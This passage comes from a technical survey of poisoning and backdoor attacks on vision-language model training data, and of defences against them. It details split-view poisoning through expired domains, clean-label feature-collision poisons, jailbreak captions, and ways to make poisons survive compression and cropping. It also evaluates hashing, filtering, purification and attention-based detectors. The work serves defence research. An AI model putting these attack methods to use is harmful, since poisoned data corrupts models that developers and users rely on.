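LAION, COYO and CC12M don't contain images. They are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. By then, an address may return a different image from the one the list's makers saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe an attack that exploits this, which they call split-view poisoning:

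1. The attacker searches the list for images on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them.
2. The attacker buys the domains that host the most images per dollar, or those whose images have useful captions.
3. The attacker puts altered images at the listed addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives them.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each by buying expired domains, for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. They counted more than 800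 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only an error message.

The attacker can't edit the captions, so this route suits attacks that change only images, such as CBV. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained on this copy misclassified the attacker's chosen image 60% of the time. The experiment tested pretraining, so it doesn't show what the same images would do in visual instruction tuning.

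However, instruction sets reuse images from such lists. Xu and colleagues, for example, used 3,500 descriptions of images from Conceptual Captions, one of the ten vulnerable datasets, as clean data. Many instruction sets include the image files themselves, which prevents anyone from swapping the images later but also keeps any that were swapped before the makers downloaded them.

The maintainers of a list can protect its users by including a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes completely if the file changes at all. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six of the datasets began publishing hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

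Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. A developer who enforced the check would lose 62% of the images that still load, which is a strong reason to skip it. COYO-700M instead uses perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, but an attacker can alter an image while keeping its perceptual hash the same. Neither kind of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when the list's makers first downloaded it.

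### Reading every example

Checking all 665,000 of LLaVA-1.5's instruction examples at ten seconds each would take one person about 1,850 hours, or 46 working weeks. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $37,000, which a company could afford. Checking FineVision's 89 million turns at the same speed would take 247,000 hours.

By reading the text, the reviewer would find ImgTrojan's jailbreak paragraphs and the fixed refusals used in many backdoor attacks. Comparing the text with the images would also expose cars described as bananas and captions that describe a small picture pasted into the corner. But the reviewer would probably still have approved every Shadowcast example after 1,850 hours, because the texts are true and a person can hardly see the pixel changes.

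Developers more often check a sample. If 50 of the 665,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 7% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, a reviewer would have to read about 39,000 examples, which takes 107 hours. Sampling can therefore find common errors, but it is likely to miss a small number of deliberate ones, even when each is obvious.

A model can read training texts faster than a person can. Tao and colleagues used a reward model, which scores how good a text is, to score clean texts and ImgTrojan's poisoned texts, which consist of a jailbreak prompt followed by the image's ordinary description. The clean texts scored from −2.55 to 7.73. The poisoned texts scored from −2.96 to 1.54 with the fictional-character prompt and from −4.10 to 0.11 with the opposite-self prompt. Because the ranges overlap, any cut-off that removes all the poisoned texts also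 removes some clean ones. Tao and colleagues report only the highest and lowest scores, so it isn't clear how much clean text a developer would lose.

They also point out that even a good detector may miss something. If it finds each poisoned example with a probability of 99%, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

How much a missed poisoned example matters depends on the attack. One example may be enough for ImgTrojan, although there is little evidence for that. Shadowcast needed about 30 examples to pass a 60% success rate, so a filter that missed only one would have defeated it.

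### Scoring how well image and text match

Compilers of web data usually filter image-text pairs with CLIP. If $F$ and $G$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, the score of an image $I$ with text $y$ is

$$\cos\big(F(I), G(y)\big)$$

and the filter drops pairs that score below a threshold, often 0.3. This should remove a photograph of a beach with a caption about car insurance.

Tao and colleagues report that 78% of ImgTrojan's poisoned pairs pass this filter. In the pairs they tested, the image's true caption follows the jailbreak text, which gives CLIP some text that matches the image. The score fell by only 0.028 on average. Their main attack replaces the whole caption with a jailbreak text, so the 78% figure does not cover it.

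The pairs that passed the filter were also nearly useless to an attacker. When Tao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs in this format, it gave harmful answers 17.1% of the time with the opposite-self text and 3.7% with the other text, compared with 83.5% and 28.1% in the main attack. Even 17.1% is lower than the unmodified model's rate without a jailbreak. They don't report how many of the effective pairs pass the filter.

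A third format, which puts the true caption before the jailbreak text, is more worrying. The attack succeeded 48.6% and 22.0% of the time with it. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, and the captions in this dataset average 230, so a filter that truncates the text to fit would often score only the true caption. Tao and colleagues don't give filter results for this format.

Feature collision presents the filter with a different problem, because the text is true and the image looks right. In principle, a CLIP score could still expose it. The attacker has given a lemon photograph the features of a lime, so with a perfect match

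$$\cos\big(F(x_p), G(\text{“a lemon”})\big) = \cos\big(F(x_o), G(\text{“a lemon”})\big)$$

With the caption "a lemon", the poisoned lemon image gets the same score as a photograph of a lime. If lemon photographs score about 0.32 with this caption and limes about 0.27, the poisoned image falls below the threshold. The more closely the attacker matches the lime's features, the worse the image and caption match according to that encoder.

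In practice, the signal may be weak. Attackers can choose similar concepts, whose scores differ little, and many unpoisoned pairs also score poorly. The score depends only on CLIP's summary vector, which may change less if the attacker instead matches the vectors that LLaVA-1.5's language model receives. The filter may also use a different encoder from the one the attacker targeted. Tao and colleagues, for example, used ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP network than LLaVA-1.5's. On such an encoder, the poisoned lemon image may still score much as an unaltered one would.

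Nobody seems to have published this measurement for poisoned instruction data. Xu and colleagues don't report similarity scores for Shadowcast's images and leave defences to future work. The test would take little compute, since it requires only scoring the 200 poisoned pairs and their unaltered originals with several encoders.

Newer filters measure more than similarity. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) compares several, including one that uses a VLM to rate how well the text matches the image, how detailed it is and how well written it is. Shadowcast's texts would probably score well on all three, because they describe the image in detail and were polished by a language model. Such a filter could raise the poison rate. If it kept 10% of ordinary web pairs and half of the poisoned ones, a rate of 0.01% would rise to about 0.05%.

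### Removing duplicates and rewriting captions

Wiedmann and colleagues looked for near-duplicates with a network trained to recognise copies of an image, and flagged pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. This detects the same photograph submitted many times by an attacker, but not poisoned images that are each made from a different photograph. Shadowcast needed only 50 of those in its small training set.

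A search for duplicates could still expose a poisoned image if the dataset also contains the unaltered original, but the people compiling the dataset may not remove it. Wiedmann and colleagues used duplicates mainly to decide which subsets to merge, so both copies could stay in the collection. They also searched for training images that resemble those in 66 public benchmarks, but left the matches in the released data because a similar image doesn't prove that a test question has leaked.

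Having another model rewrite the captions is more effective against poisoned text. It removes jailbreak paragraphs, fixed refusals and the praise of vitamins in Shadowcast's salad captions. But it works only where the response is a description, because a new caption can't replace the answer to a question about a chart. FineVision also keeps the original captions and puts them after newly written instructions.

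Whether recaptioning stops a feature-collision attack depends on whether the perturbation also fools the captioning model. If that model uses the encoder the attacker targeted, the poisoned lemon produces lime-like features and the model captions it "a lime". The new pair correctly links lime-like features to the word "lime", so the poison becomes harmless. If the model uses an unrelated encoder, it captions the image "a lemon", and the poison still works. This prediction is theoretical and assumes a perfect feature match, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

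If someone has poisoned the model that rewrites the captions, its false descriptions end up in every dataset it captions. Tao and colleagues mention a similar risk when developers train small VLMs on the outputs of larger ones. Using several captioning models, as *MONET* describes, limits how much damage one poisoned model can do.

### Altered images that protect people

Some people alter images to protect themselves. DP²-VL (March 2026), the tool for private photographs mentioned earlier, makes changes as small as Shadowcast's. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs of ten people, then tested how often the model identified these people in new, unaltered pictures.

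| Share of training photographs protected | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified after a general request for a description | 94.0% | 84.6% | 83.6% | 58.6% | 50.7% | 2.1% |
| Identified after a direct question | 95.2% | 89.1% | 85.1% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 7.2% |

The protection works very well only if every photograph has it. With 80% of the photographs protected, the model still identified people at least half the time. Most people already have unprotected pictures online, some posted by friends, so few could protect all their photographs. Miao and colleagues also computed the changes separately for each VLM they tested, but a real user wouldn't know which model a stranger would choose. JPEG compression and other image cleaning also weaken the protection.

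Artists use similar tools. Glaze, from researchers at the University of Chicago, alters pictures so that image generators can't easily learn an artist's style. Nightshade, from the same group, aims to make generators trained on its altered pictures confuse one subject with another. The effect of these tools on visual instruction tuning is unclear.

These tools make attackers harder to find. An altered picture in a web crawl may come from an artist or a private person rather than someone trying to mislead a VLM's users. A developer may want to drop it either way, since the alteration can harm the model and may mean the owner doesn't want the picture used for training.

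### Whether anyone has found a poisoned set

No public report appears to document a deliberately poisoned visual instruction set outside research. Harmful material does get in by accident. Zong and colleagues' classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data as harmful, and nobody has suggested that an attacker put them there.

The most thorough search for real attacks, by Carlini and colleagues, covered web-linked images. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. Among the Conceptual Captions domains hosting more than ten images, they found one, owned by a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images, or 43% of those listed, had changed within months of the dataset's release. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

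That search took place around 2022, before most attacks on instruction-tuned VLMs appeared, and it could find only attackers who had bought a domain. It would have missed a poisoned dataset uploaded to a public hub under an ordinary account. The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, since someone would probably have noticed a crude one. It is much weaker evidence that clean-label poisoning is rare, because the usual checks on instruction data would probably miss it.

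## Removing perturbations from training images

A developer who can't tell which images carry a clean-label poison can process all of them to remove fine pixel patterns while keeping the visible content. In the grocer's dataset, a poisoned photograph of a lemon would then regain roughly the features of a lemon. Since its caption was already correct, the example would no longer teach the model anything false. This approach discards no data, but the processing must damage the perturbation more than the picture.

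### Four ways to process an image

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Finer patterns generally get larger steps, because people barely notice errors in them. At quality 50, the standard table for brightness has steps from 10 to 121. A step of 100 rounds strengths of 20 and 28 both to 0, which erases the difference between them, while a step of 10 rounds them to 20 and 30. At quality 75 the steps are half as large, so more of a perturbation survives. Compression takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

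*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines this effect on poisons made for image generators. The pixel changes in these poisons tend towards the finer patterns. Before compression, the changes clustered around two values. After compression at quality 25, they followed a single bell-shaped distribution, much like random errors, which have little effect on an encoder's output.

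Random resizing and cropping picks part of the image and stretches it to the encoder's input size. This blends neighbouring pixels and shifts them relative to the encoder's square patches. It takes very little compute, and each training pass can use a new crop. But a crop can cut out something the caption mentions.

Adding random noise alone would be a weak defence in the case of the made-up linear feature used earlier. Noise as strong as the perturbation would leave the attacker's shift at about 10.6, and noise ten times as strong would change it by only 0.18. Noise may disrupt a real encoder more, because a real encoder isn't linear.

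Diffusion purification, often called DiffPure after an early version, adds noise and then removes it. For an image $x$ and random noise $z$, the first half computes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, z$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ grows. A diffusion model then works back to a clean image, one step at a time. It has learned what ordinary photographs look like, so it rebuilds the lemon but has little reason to rebuild a faint pattern that ordinary photographs lack.

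The number of steps determines how much of the image is lost. In a common schedule of 1,000 steps, the first 100 add noise with a standard deviation of about 41 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, five times Shadowcast's limit of 8. After 250 steps, the noise is about 88 levels and the image retains 72% of its contrast. DiffPure uses the same number of steps for every image. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) treats this as a weakness and describes a way to find the smallest sufficient number for each image. *CoDefend* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on pairs of adversarial and clean images so that it learns to remove adversarial changes. Both methods clean the images that users give to a finished VLM, not its training data.

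Purification takes far more compute than the other three methods because every denoising step runs a large network. CBV, the attack that makes poisons with a diffusion model, takes about 29 seconds per image. At that speed, 665,000 images would take about 5,400 hours on one graphics card, and FineVision's 17 million would take about 137,000 hours. Purification should be faster because it doesn't need the CLIP guidance that CBV computes at every step, but it would still take a lot of compute for a large dataset.

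### Shadowcast after cropping and compression

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to test whether their poisons survive two of these methods. The attack remained effective on all four tasks when training used random resizing and cropping that the attacker hadn't prepared for, and on three of the four when they compressed every training image with JPEG before training.

The paper shows the success rates as curves and doesn't give the JPEG quality in its text, so it is hard to interpret why one attack failed. If the compression was mild, a stronger setting might stop the other three attacks too, but the developer couldn't compress the images much further without degrading them if the setting was already strong.

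Xu and colleagues tested cropping because earlier work had found that such augmentation weakens poisoning of image classifiers. One possible reason for the different result is that most of a cropped image still contains the perturbation, and a model can learn part of the attacker's intended association from a partial match of features. In the simplified additive model from earlier, if processing reduced each poison's effect to a quarter, 200 processed poisons would have the same effect as 50 unprocessed ones. A defence that only weakens the poison therefore means the attacker needs more poisons, which may be easier to notice, but it doesn't rule out the attack.

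### Attackers who prepare for the processing

An attacker who expects the developer to crop or compress images can include that step in the optimisation. Write $T$ for the processing, including its random choices. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{x_p} \; \mathbb{E}_T \, \lVert F(T(x_p)) - F(x_o) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p - x_d \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

This is the Shadowcast objective, except that the features come from the processed image. For random cropping, the attacker draws a new crop at each step, computes its features, and backpropagates through the encoder and the crop to the original pixels. Over many steps, this favours changes that work for most crops.

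JPEG needs an extra trick because of its rounding. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so working backwards gives the attacker no direction in which to move. Xu and colleagues used a differentiable substitute for JPEG that Shin and Song published in 2017. It replaces the rounded value $\lfloor r \rceil$ with

$$\lfloor r \rceil + (r - \lfloor r \rceil)^3$$

which stays close to the rounded value but has a slope almost everywhere.

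The attack worked better when Xu and colleagues crafted the poisons with the same random resizing and cropping that training used. Crafting them through the JPEG substitute also improved the attack in most cases.

JPEG compression can even help an attacker who knows the quantization table. With a step of 16, JPEG rounds a frequency coefficient of 23 to 16 and one of 25 to 32, so it enlarges the attacker's change of 2 to 16.

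An attacker who doesn't know the exact compression settings can still avoid relying on the patterns that compression removes. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) presents a method for making images useless for training by spreading a perturbation over both coarse and fine patterns. Image classifiers trained on the altered images stayed near random-guessing accuracy across a wide range of JPEG qualities, even when compression was combined with a filter that removes fine detail. An initial test on CLIP suggests that the method can also disrupt training on images and text, but the paper doesn't test poisoned instruction data.

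Diffusion purification is harder for an attacker to prepare for. The attacker would have to compute gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory and time, and the purifier uses different noise on each run. An approximation that needs less memory and time is to compute the gradient at the purified image and apply it directly to the original pixels. Nobody seems to have published either approach for poisoned VLM training data, so the attack may seem difficult more because it hasn't been tried than because the defence is strong.

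Testing a defence on poisons that weren't designed to survive it shows only how well it works against attackers who ignore it. Developers of open models often publish their training recipes, including how they process images, so attackers can copy the processing. Keeping it secret would help somewhat, because attackers can't observe the training run and adjust, but they could still optimise their poisons against several likely kinds of processing at once. A convincing test would give the attacker the exact crop settings, JPEG quality or purifier, and measure how many poisons the attack needs to succeed.

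### Purification of a VLM's training images

Only one published study seems to have applied diffusion purification to a VLM's training images before fine-tuning. In it, Miao and colleagues (March 2026) tested their tool for protecting private photographs. The roles are reversed here because the owner of the photographs adds the perturbation, and the stranger who wants to train a model on them tries to remove it. A higher identification rate after processing means the processing weakened the poison.

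The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B identified the person in new, unaltered photographs. All the training photographs were protected, except in the last row.

| Processing of the training photographs | General request | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Random resizing | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Random cropping | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| Noise, standard deviation 5 | 20.1% | 25.6% |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 15.0% | 14.4% |
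| JPEG, quality 75 | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| DiffPure, 250 steps | 22.3% | 26.8% |
| Blur, 5 × 5 pixels | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| Unprotected photographs, no processing | 94.0% | 95.2% |

No method came close to reversing the poison's effect. With the general request, the best DiffPure setting recovered 26 of the 92 percentage points that the protection had removed. Miao and colleagues conclude that purification weakens the protection more noticeably than JPEG does, but it recovered only about 4 points more than JPEG at quality 50. That difference is weak evidence that purification works better, because the identity test uses only 250 photographs of ten people, and some of those photographs were also used in training.

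Simple blurring recovered more than diffusion did. However, Miao and colleagues observed that after heavy blurring, the model tended to repeat what it had memorised in fine-tuning, whatever image it received, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky.

Miao and colleagues applied random blur, noise, resizing, cropping and occlusion while optimising the perturbations, but not JPEG compression or a diffusion model. Including blur evidently didn't make the poison immune to it.

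These results don't transfer directly to an attack such as Shadowcast. The privacy tool only has to push features away from their normal values, and many different shifts achieve this. Shadowcast has to move the features of a lemon image to one particular place, so the same processing might disrupt it more. But the privacy tool has to spoil nearly all the photographs of a person, while an attacker may need only a few dozen poisoned images to still work after processing. Testing this would require purifying Shadowcast's images and repeating the original training.

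### Text, charts and small objects

Steps that remove fine perturbations can also erase small details in the image. No published test seems to measure how purifying the training images affects a VLM's ability to read text, interpret charts or recognise small objects.

Miao and colleagues found indirect evidence that purification damages images. Identification was lower after 250 steps of DiffPure than after 100 in all seven of their scenarios, with both kinds of question. They suggest that stronger purification distorts the content as well as removing the perturbation. Training on purified copies of the unprotected photographs would show how much of the gap comes from this distortion, but they don't report that test.

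Documents are probably more vulnerable than faces to diffusion purification. Enough noise can hide a thin digit on a receipt, and the diffusion model may then draw a plausible but different one. If an 8 becomes a 3, a correctly labelled example becomes a mislabelled one, because the original answer no longer matches the image. JPEG compression and blur are less likely to replace one digit with another, though they can make digits illegible.

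A developer could exempt charts and documents from purification, but attackers could then put their poisons in those images. Dashboard photographs would be a difficult case because warning lights are small, and processing strong enough to remove the poison might also remove the details that distinguish an engine light from a fuel light.

### Poisons that processing leaves in place

Processing can remove a perturbation only if it is finer or less natural than the image's content. A blue square in the corner and the small pictures that Lin and colleagues pasted into training images are visible parts of the picture, so compression and denoising generally don't remove them, though random cropping sometimes cuts them off. A red balloon on a road or a mug on a robot's table is an ordinary object, so a good purifier should preserve it.

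Processing the images doesn't remove text triggers or ImgTrojan's jailbreak captions, because they aren't in the pixels. It can remove a faint noise trigger from a dirty-label example, but it leaves the false response. Suppose the grocer's 20 poisoned photographs carried an invisible pattern instead of a blue square. Purification would remove the pattern, leaving ordinary photographs paired with the response "This item is free." The model would have no pattern to associate with the response, so the backdoor probably wouldn't form, but the false responses would still be in the training set.

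*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead replaces the responses and leaves the images unchanged. It studies models that generate text by denoising rather than one token at a time. The backdoored model answers each training example again with the most influential image features masked, and the developer then fine-tunes it on the new answers. This suits backdoors whose poisoned examples contain false responses. It would probably do little against Shadowcast, because the text in Shadowcast's examples is already correct and the altered images would stay in the data.

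CBV's images may also withstand purification. A purifier pulls images towards those a diffusion model would typically generate, and a diffusion model made these images, so purification is unlikely to restore the originals. But the guidance from CLIP might leave fine patterns that the attack depends on, and purification could remove those. Guo and colleagues tested CBV against four other defences but not against JPEG or purification.

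## Finding and discarding poisoned examples

A developer who can't recognise poisoned examples by looking at them can train on the full dataset, then search for examples that the trained model processes differently from the rest. The developer discards those, returns to the original weights and trains again on what remains. This takes a second training run but doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like.

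Three filters of this kind for VLMs came out between May 2025 and October 2026, and all of them use the model's attention weights. When a VLM writes a token, each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier token. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much the head takes from each token. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

### Attention that collapses onto a patch

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, observed that a backdoored model concentrates its attention on a trigger patch and neglects the rest of the picture. Their filter, BYE, measures this concentration by the entropy of the attention weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$ on the $T$ image tokens:

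$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \log a_t$$

If attention is spread evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, the entropy is about 6.4. If it all falls on four of them, the entropy is 1.4. The filter works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each training example, record the attention from the first token of the answer to the image, and compute its entropy in every layer.
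3. In each layer, fit two bell curves to the entropies of all examples. Keep the layer only if the distance between the curves' centres is at least twice their combined spread.
4. Average each example's entropy over the layers kept, fit two bell curves again, and discard the examples that belong to the lower one.

The test attack put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the training images and changed the responses for those images to "Backdoor Attack!". In the table, recall is the share of poisoned examples that BYE discarded, and precision is the share of discarded examples that were poisoned. The last two columns compare training on all the data with training on the filtered data.

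| Model and dataset | Recall | Precision | ASR | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, science questions | 94.7% | 98.8% | 97.3% → 0.05% | 91.7 → 89.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, diagrams | 86.4% | 99.9% | 87.9% → 0.0% | 80.5 → 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 80.3% | 95.8% | 82.8% → 1.4% | 71.0 → 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, satellite images | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% → 0.0% | 72.0 → 72.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, science questions | 97.9% | 92.4% | 97.1% → 9.0% | 91.5 → 92.1 |
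| InternVL2.5-8B, diagrams | 91.0% | 98.9% | 92.1% → 6.9% | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, captions | 82.0% | 95.7% | 76.6% → 12.4% | 48.6 → 47.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, satellite images | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.8% → 7.2% | 65.2 → 66.1 |

Discarding a random fifth of the data instead left every success rate above 76%.

The attack's remaining success rate doesn't follow the number of poisoned examples BYE missed. On captions with LLaVA-1.5, BYE missed 197 of 1,000 poisoned examples, yet the attack almost stopped working. The missed examples may be those whose trigger the model hardly responded to. On satellite images with InternVL2.5, BYE missed only two, yet the attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time. Two examples are unlikely to teach the model a backdoor, so something else may explain that figure.

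BYE also depends on the cut-off in step 3. With no cut-off, precision fell to 48%, and with a cut-off of 3 no layer qualified. Rong and colleagues compared these settings using the true poison labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

### Attention to text the attacker can't change

A trigger picture blended over the whole image gives the model's attention no single region to concentrate on, so the attention doesn't necessarily collapse. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) tested BYE against this trigger in *TCAP*. On two datasets with LLaVA-NeXT-8B, BYE discarded clean examples and kept poisoned ones. The retrained model got every ordinary question wrong and gave the attacker's response to every triggered image.

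Their own filter, TCAP, ignores where in the picture the model looks. It divides the input into the system text (the fixed instructions and the markers around each turn), the image and the user's question, then adds up each head's attention to each part:

$$\alpha_{\text{system}} + \alpha_{\text{image}} + \alpha_{\text{question}} = 1$$

In a backdoored model, a few heads in the later layers divide their attention abnormally when the trigger is present. Some shift attention from the system text to the part of the input that contains the trigger, while others do the reverse. TCAP tracks only $\alpha_{\text{system}}$, because the system text is the same in every example and a data contributor can't alter it.

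1. Fine-tune on the suspect data and record $\alpha_{\text{system}}$ for every example and every head in the last eight layers, again at the first token of the answer.
2. For each head, fit between one and five bell curves to the values, and separate a minority group from the rest.
3. Keep the ten heads whose two groups overlap least.
4. Let each of these heads vote on each example. An algorithm estimates how reliable each head is, weights the votes accordingly, and discards the examples that are more likely poisoned than not.

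Liu and colleagues again poisoned 10% of the examples, using "Backdoor Attack!" as the response. The table shows recall on the science questions. Precision was between 87% and 100%.

| Trigger | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| Blended picture | 96.7% | 97.7% | 93.0% |
| Waves (SIG) | 85.4% | 82.2% | 78.1% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.4% | 70.2% | 90.0% |
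| Changes to fine and medium wave patterns | 81.0% | 89.2% | 78.2% |

They retrained models on five datasets after filtering out examples poisoned with the blended picture. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the attack's success rate fell to 6.2% or less. The exception was Qwen3-VL on the science questions, where the filter missed about 44 poisoned examples, which left the success rate at 15.6%. Clean scores dropped by at most 0.6 points, except for InternVL2.5's captioning score, which fell from 65.4 to 61.2. They report only detection results for the other image triggers. TCAP missed about 136 examples poisoned with the wave trigger on Qwen3-VL, so that attack might still work fairly often.

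TCAP also found every poisoned example triggered by the word "Hello!". A trigger made of an unusual sentence structure was harder to detect, and the attack still succeeded 23.9% of the time on InternVL2.5 after filtering.

Detection of faint triggers depends heavily on the number of heads. For the wave trigger, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.4 with six heads, 89.7 with ten, and 79.7 with twelve. A developer facing an unknown trigger couldn't tell which setting was right.

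### Following the first five tokens of the answer

*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single token gives too little evidence. Its filter, EVO-Detect, records two kinds of signal over the first five tokens of the answer.

The filter uses two signals. The first is attention in the last layer, measured by how much of it goes to the image, how concentrated it is, and how much it changes from one token to the next. The second is how much the model's next-token probabilities depend on the image and on the text. The filter computes these probabilities from the full input, from the text alone, and from the image alone, then measures how far each of the last two results is from the first. For an ordinary question about a picture, removing either the image or the text usually changes the prediction. If a phrase triggers a fixed response, removing the image changes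 the prediction very little.

The developer supplies 64 trusted examples as a baseline for judging what is odd. EVO-Detect takes the median of each signal over these examples and measures how far each suspect example departs from it. Some harmless examples, such as noisy photographs, are also unusual, so the developer supplies a pool of those as controls. A departure counts only if it clearly exceeds that of 90% of the controls. The filter averages the departures into one score and discards every example that scores above the 90th percentile of the controls.

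The table gives results on the science questions. Before filtering, all these attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time.

| Trigger | Qwen3-VL, ASR after | Qwen3-VL, clean accuracy | InternVL2.5, ASR after | InternVL2.5, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% | 2.0% | 87.2% → 90.1% |
| Blended picture | 2.0% | 89.5% → 87.0% | 1.0% | 87.7% → 89.0% |
| Slight warping | 0.0% | 89.8% → 80.0% | 2.0% | 88.5% → 82.9% |
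| Phrase | 16.0% | 88.2% → 89.0% | 11.0% | 87.4% → 89.6% |
| Sentence structure | 17.0% | 89.1% → 85.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% → 87.2% |
| Image and text together | 14.2% | 88.9% → 86.7% | 9.2% | 88.3% → 88.1% |

On Qwen3-VL, F1 was 87.3 for the phrase and 77.2 for the sentence structure. Averaged over four datasets and all six attacks, the attack success rate after filtering was 3.3% and the clean score was 74.4, compared with 74.9 without filtering.

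Ten of the twelve success rates in the table are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 triggered test cases per attack. If so, a measured 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

A developer could photograph and label the 64 examples in the trusted set in an afternoon. F1 stayed between 84 and 92 with as few as 16. Contaminating up to 5% of the trusted set, or about three of the 64 examples, did little harm when the trigger was a patch or a phrase, but detection got much worse at 10%. EVO-Detect takes about four seconds per example, twice as long as BYE or TCAP, so checking LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples would take about 750 hours.

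### The same filters in other hands

BYE and TCAP have performed worse in later papers than in the papers that introduced them. The clearest case is BYE with a patch trigger, InternVL2.5 and the science questions, a combination that all three groups tested. Rong and colleagues report an F1 of 95.1 and Liu and colleagues report 97.9, but when Huang and colleagues ran it, the attack still succeeded 83.5% of the time after filtering, and clean accuracy was only 55.6%. Chance can't explain differences this large, so at least one of the set-ups must differ in some important way.

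On newer models, BYE had trouble even with patches. In Liu and colleagues' test on Qwen3-VL, it found 99.9% of the poisoned examples, but its precision of 14.5% means it also discarded about 3,650 clean examples, or two thirds of the clean data.

TCAP also did worse when re-run. With the blended picture on Qwen3-VL, the attack still succeeded 15.6% of the time after TCAP was applied in its own paper, and 56.7% of the time in the re-run. TCAP's sensitivity to the number of heads and layers may explain part of this gap. EVO-Detect is too new for anyone else to have re-run it, but there is reason to expect weaker results when someone does, since both other methods did worse.

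### What a filter's error rates mean in a large dataset

The reported poisoning rates in these experiments range from 5% to 20% of the data. Huang and colleagues don't report a rate. An invented example shows why a lower rate matters.

Suppose 1% of a dataset's 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter removes 95% of the poisoned examples but also 2% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
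| Before filtering | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Discarded | 950 | 1,980 |
| Kept | 50 | 97,020 |

Two thirds of the examples the filter discards are clean. The poison rate falls from 1% to 0.05%, but 50 poisoned examples remain, and it isn't known whether that is enough for the attack to work in a set this large. If only 50 examples had been poisoned at the start, the filter would discard about 48 of them along with 1,999 clean ones.

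BYE flags examples in which the model's attention is concentrated on one small part of the image, as it should be when a question is about a digit on a receipt or a light on a dashboard. A developer could therefore lose many of the examples that teach the model to read small details, whereas losing 2% of the data at random would hardly affect the model.

For dirty-label attacks, a person could check the 2,930 discarded examples and restore the clean ones, which would take about eight hours at ten seconds per example. With clean-label poisons, the reviewer would restore the poisons too.

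The published filters often discard far less than 2% of the clean examples. BYE's results for LLaVA-1.5 on the science questions correspond to about 0.13%, which would be about 125 examples here. But that rate comes from a dataset in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. BYE and TCAP both look for a separate group of odd examples, and a group that makes up 1% of the data or less may be too small to fit a curve to. TCAP was tested only down to a poisoning rate of 5%, where its precision for the waves had already fallen to 81%.

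### Changing the training instead

A developer could also keep all the data and make backdoors harder to learn. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, do this for models whose encoder and language model stay frozen, so that only the adapter between them and the word embeddings train. They add a consistency term to the usual loss:

$$\ell + \alpha \Big( \lVert h(I) - h(A(I)) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert e(x) - e(A'(x)) \rVert_2^2 \Big)$$

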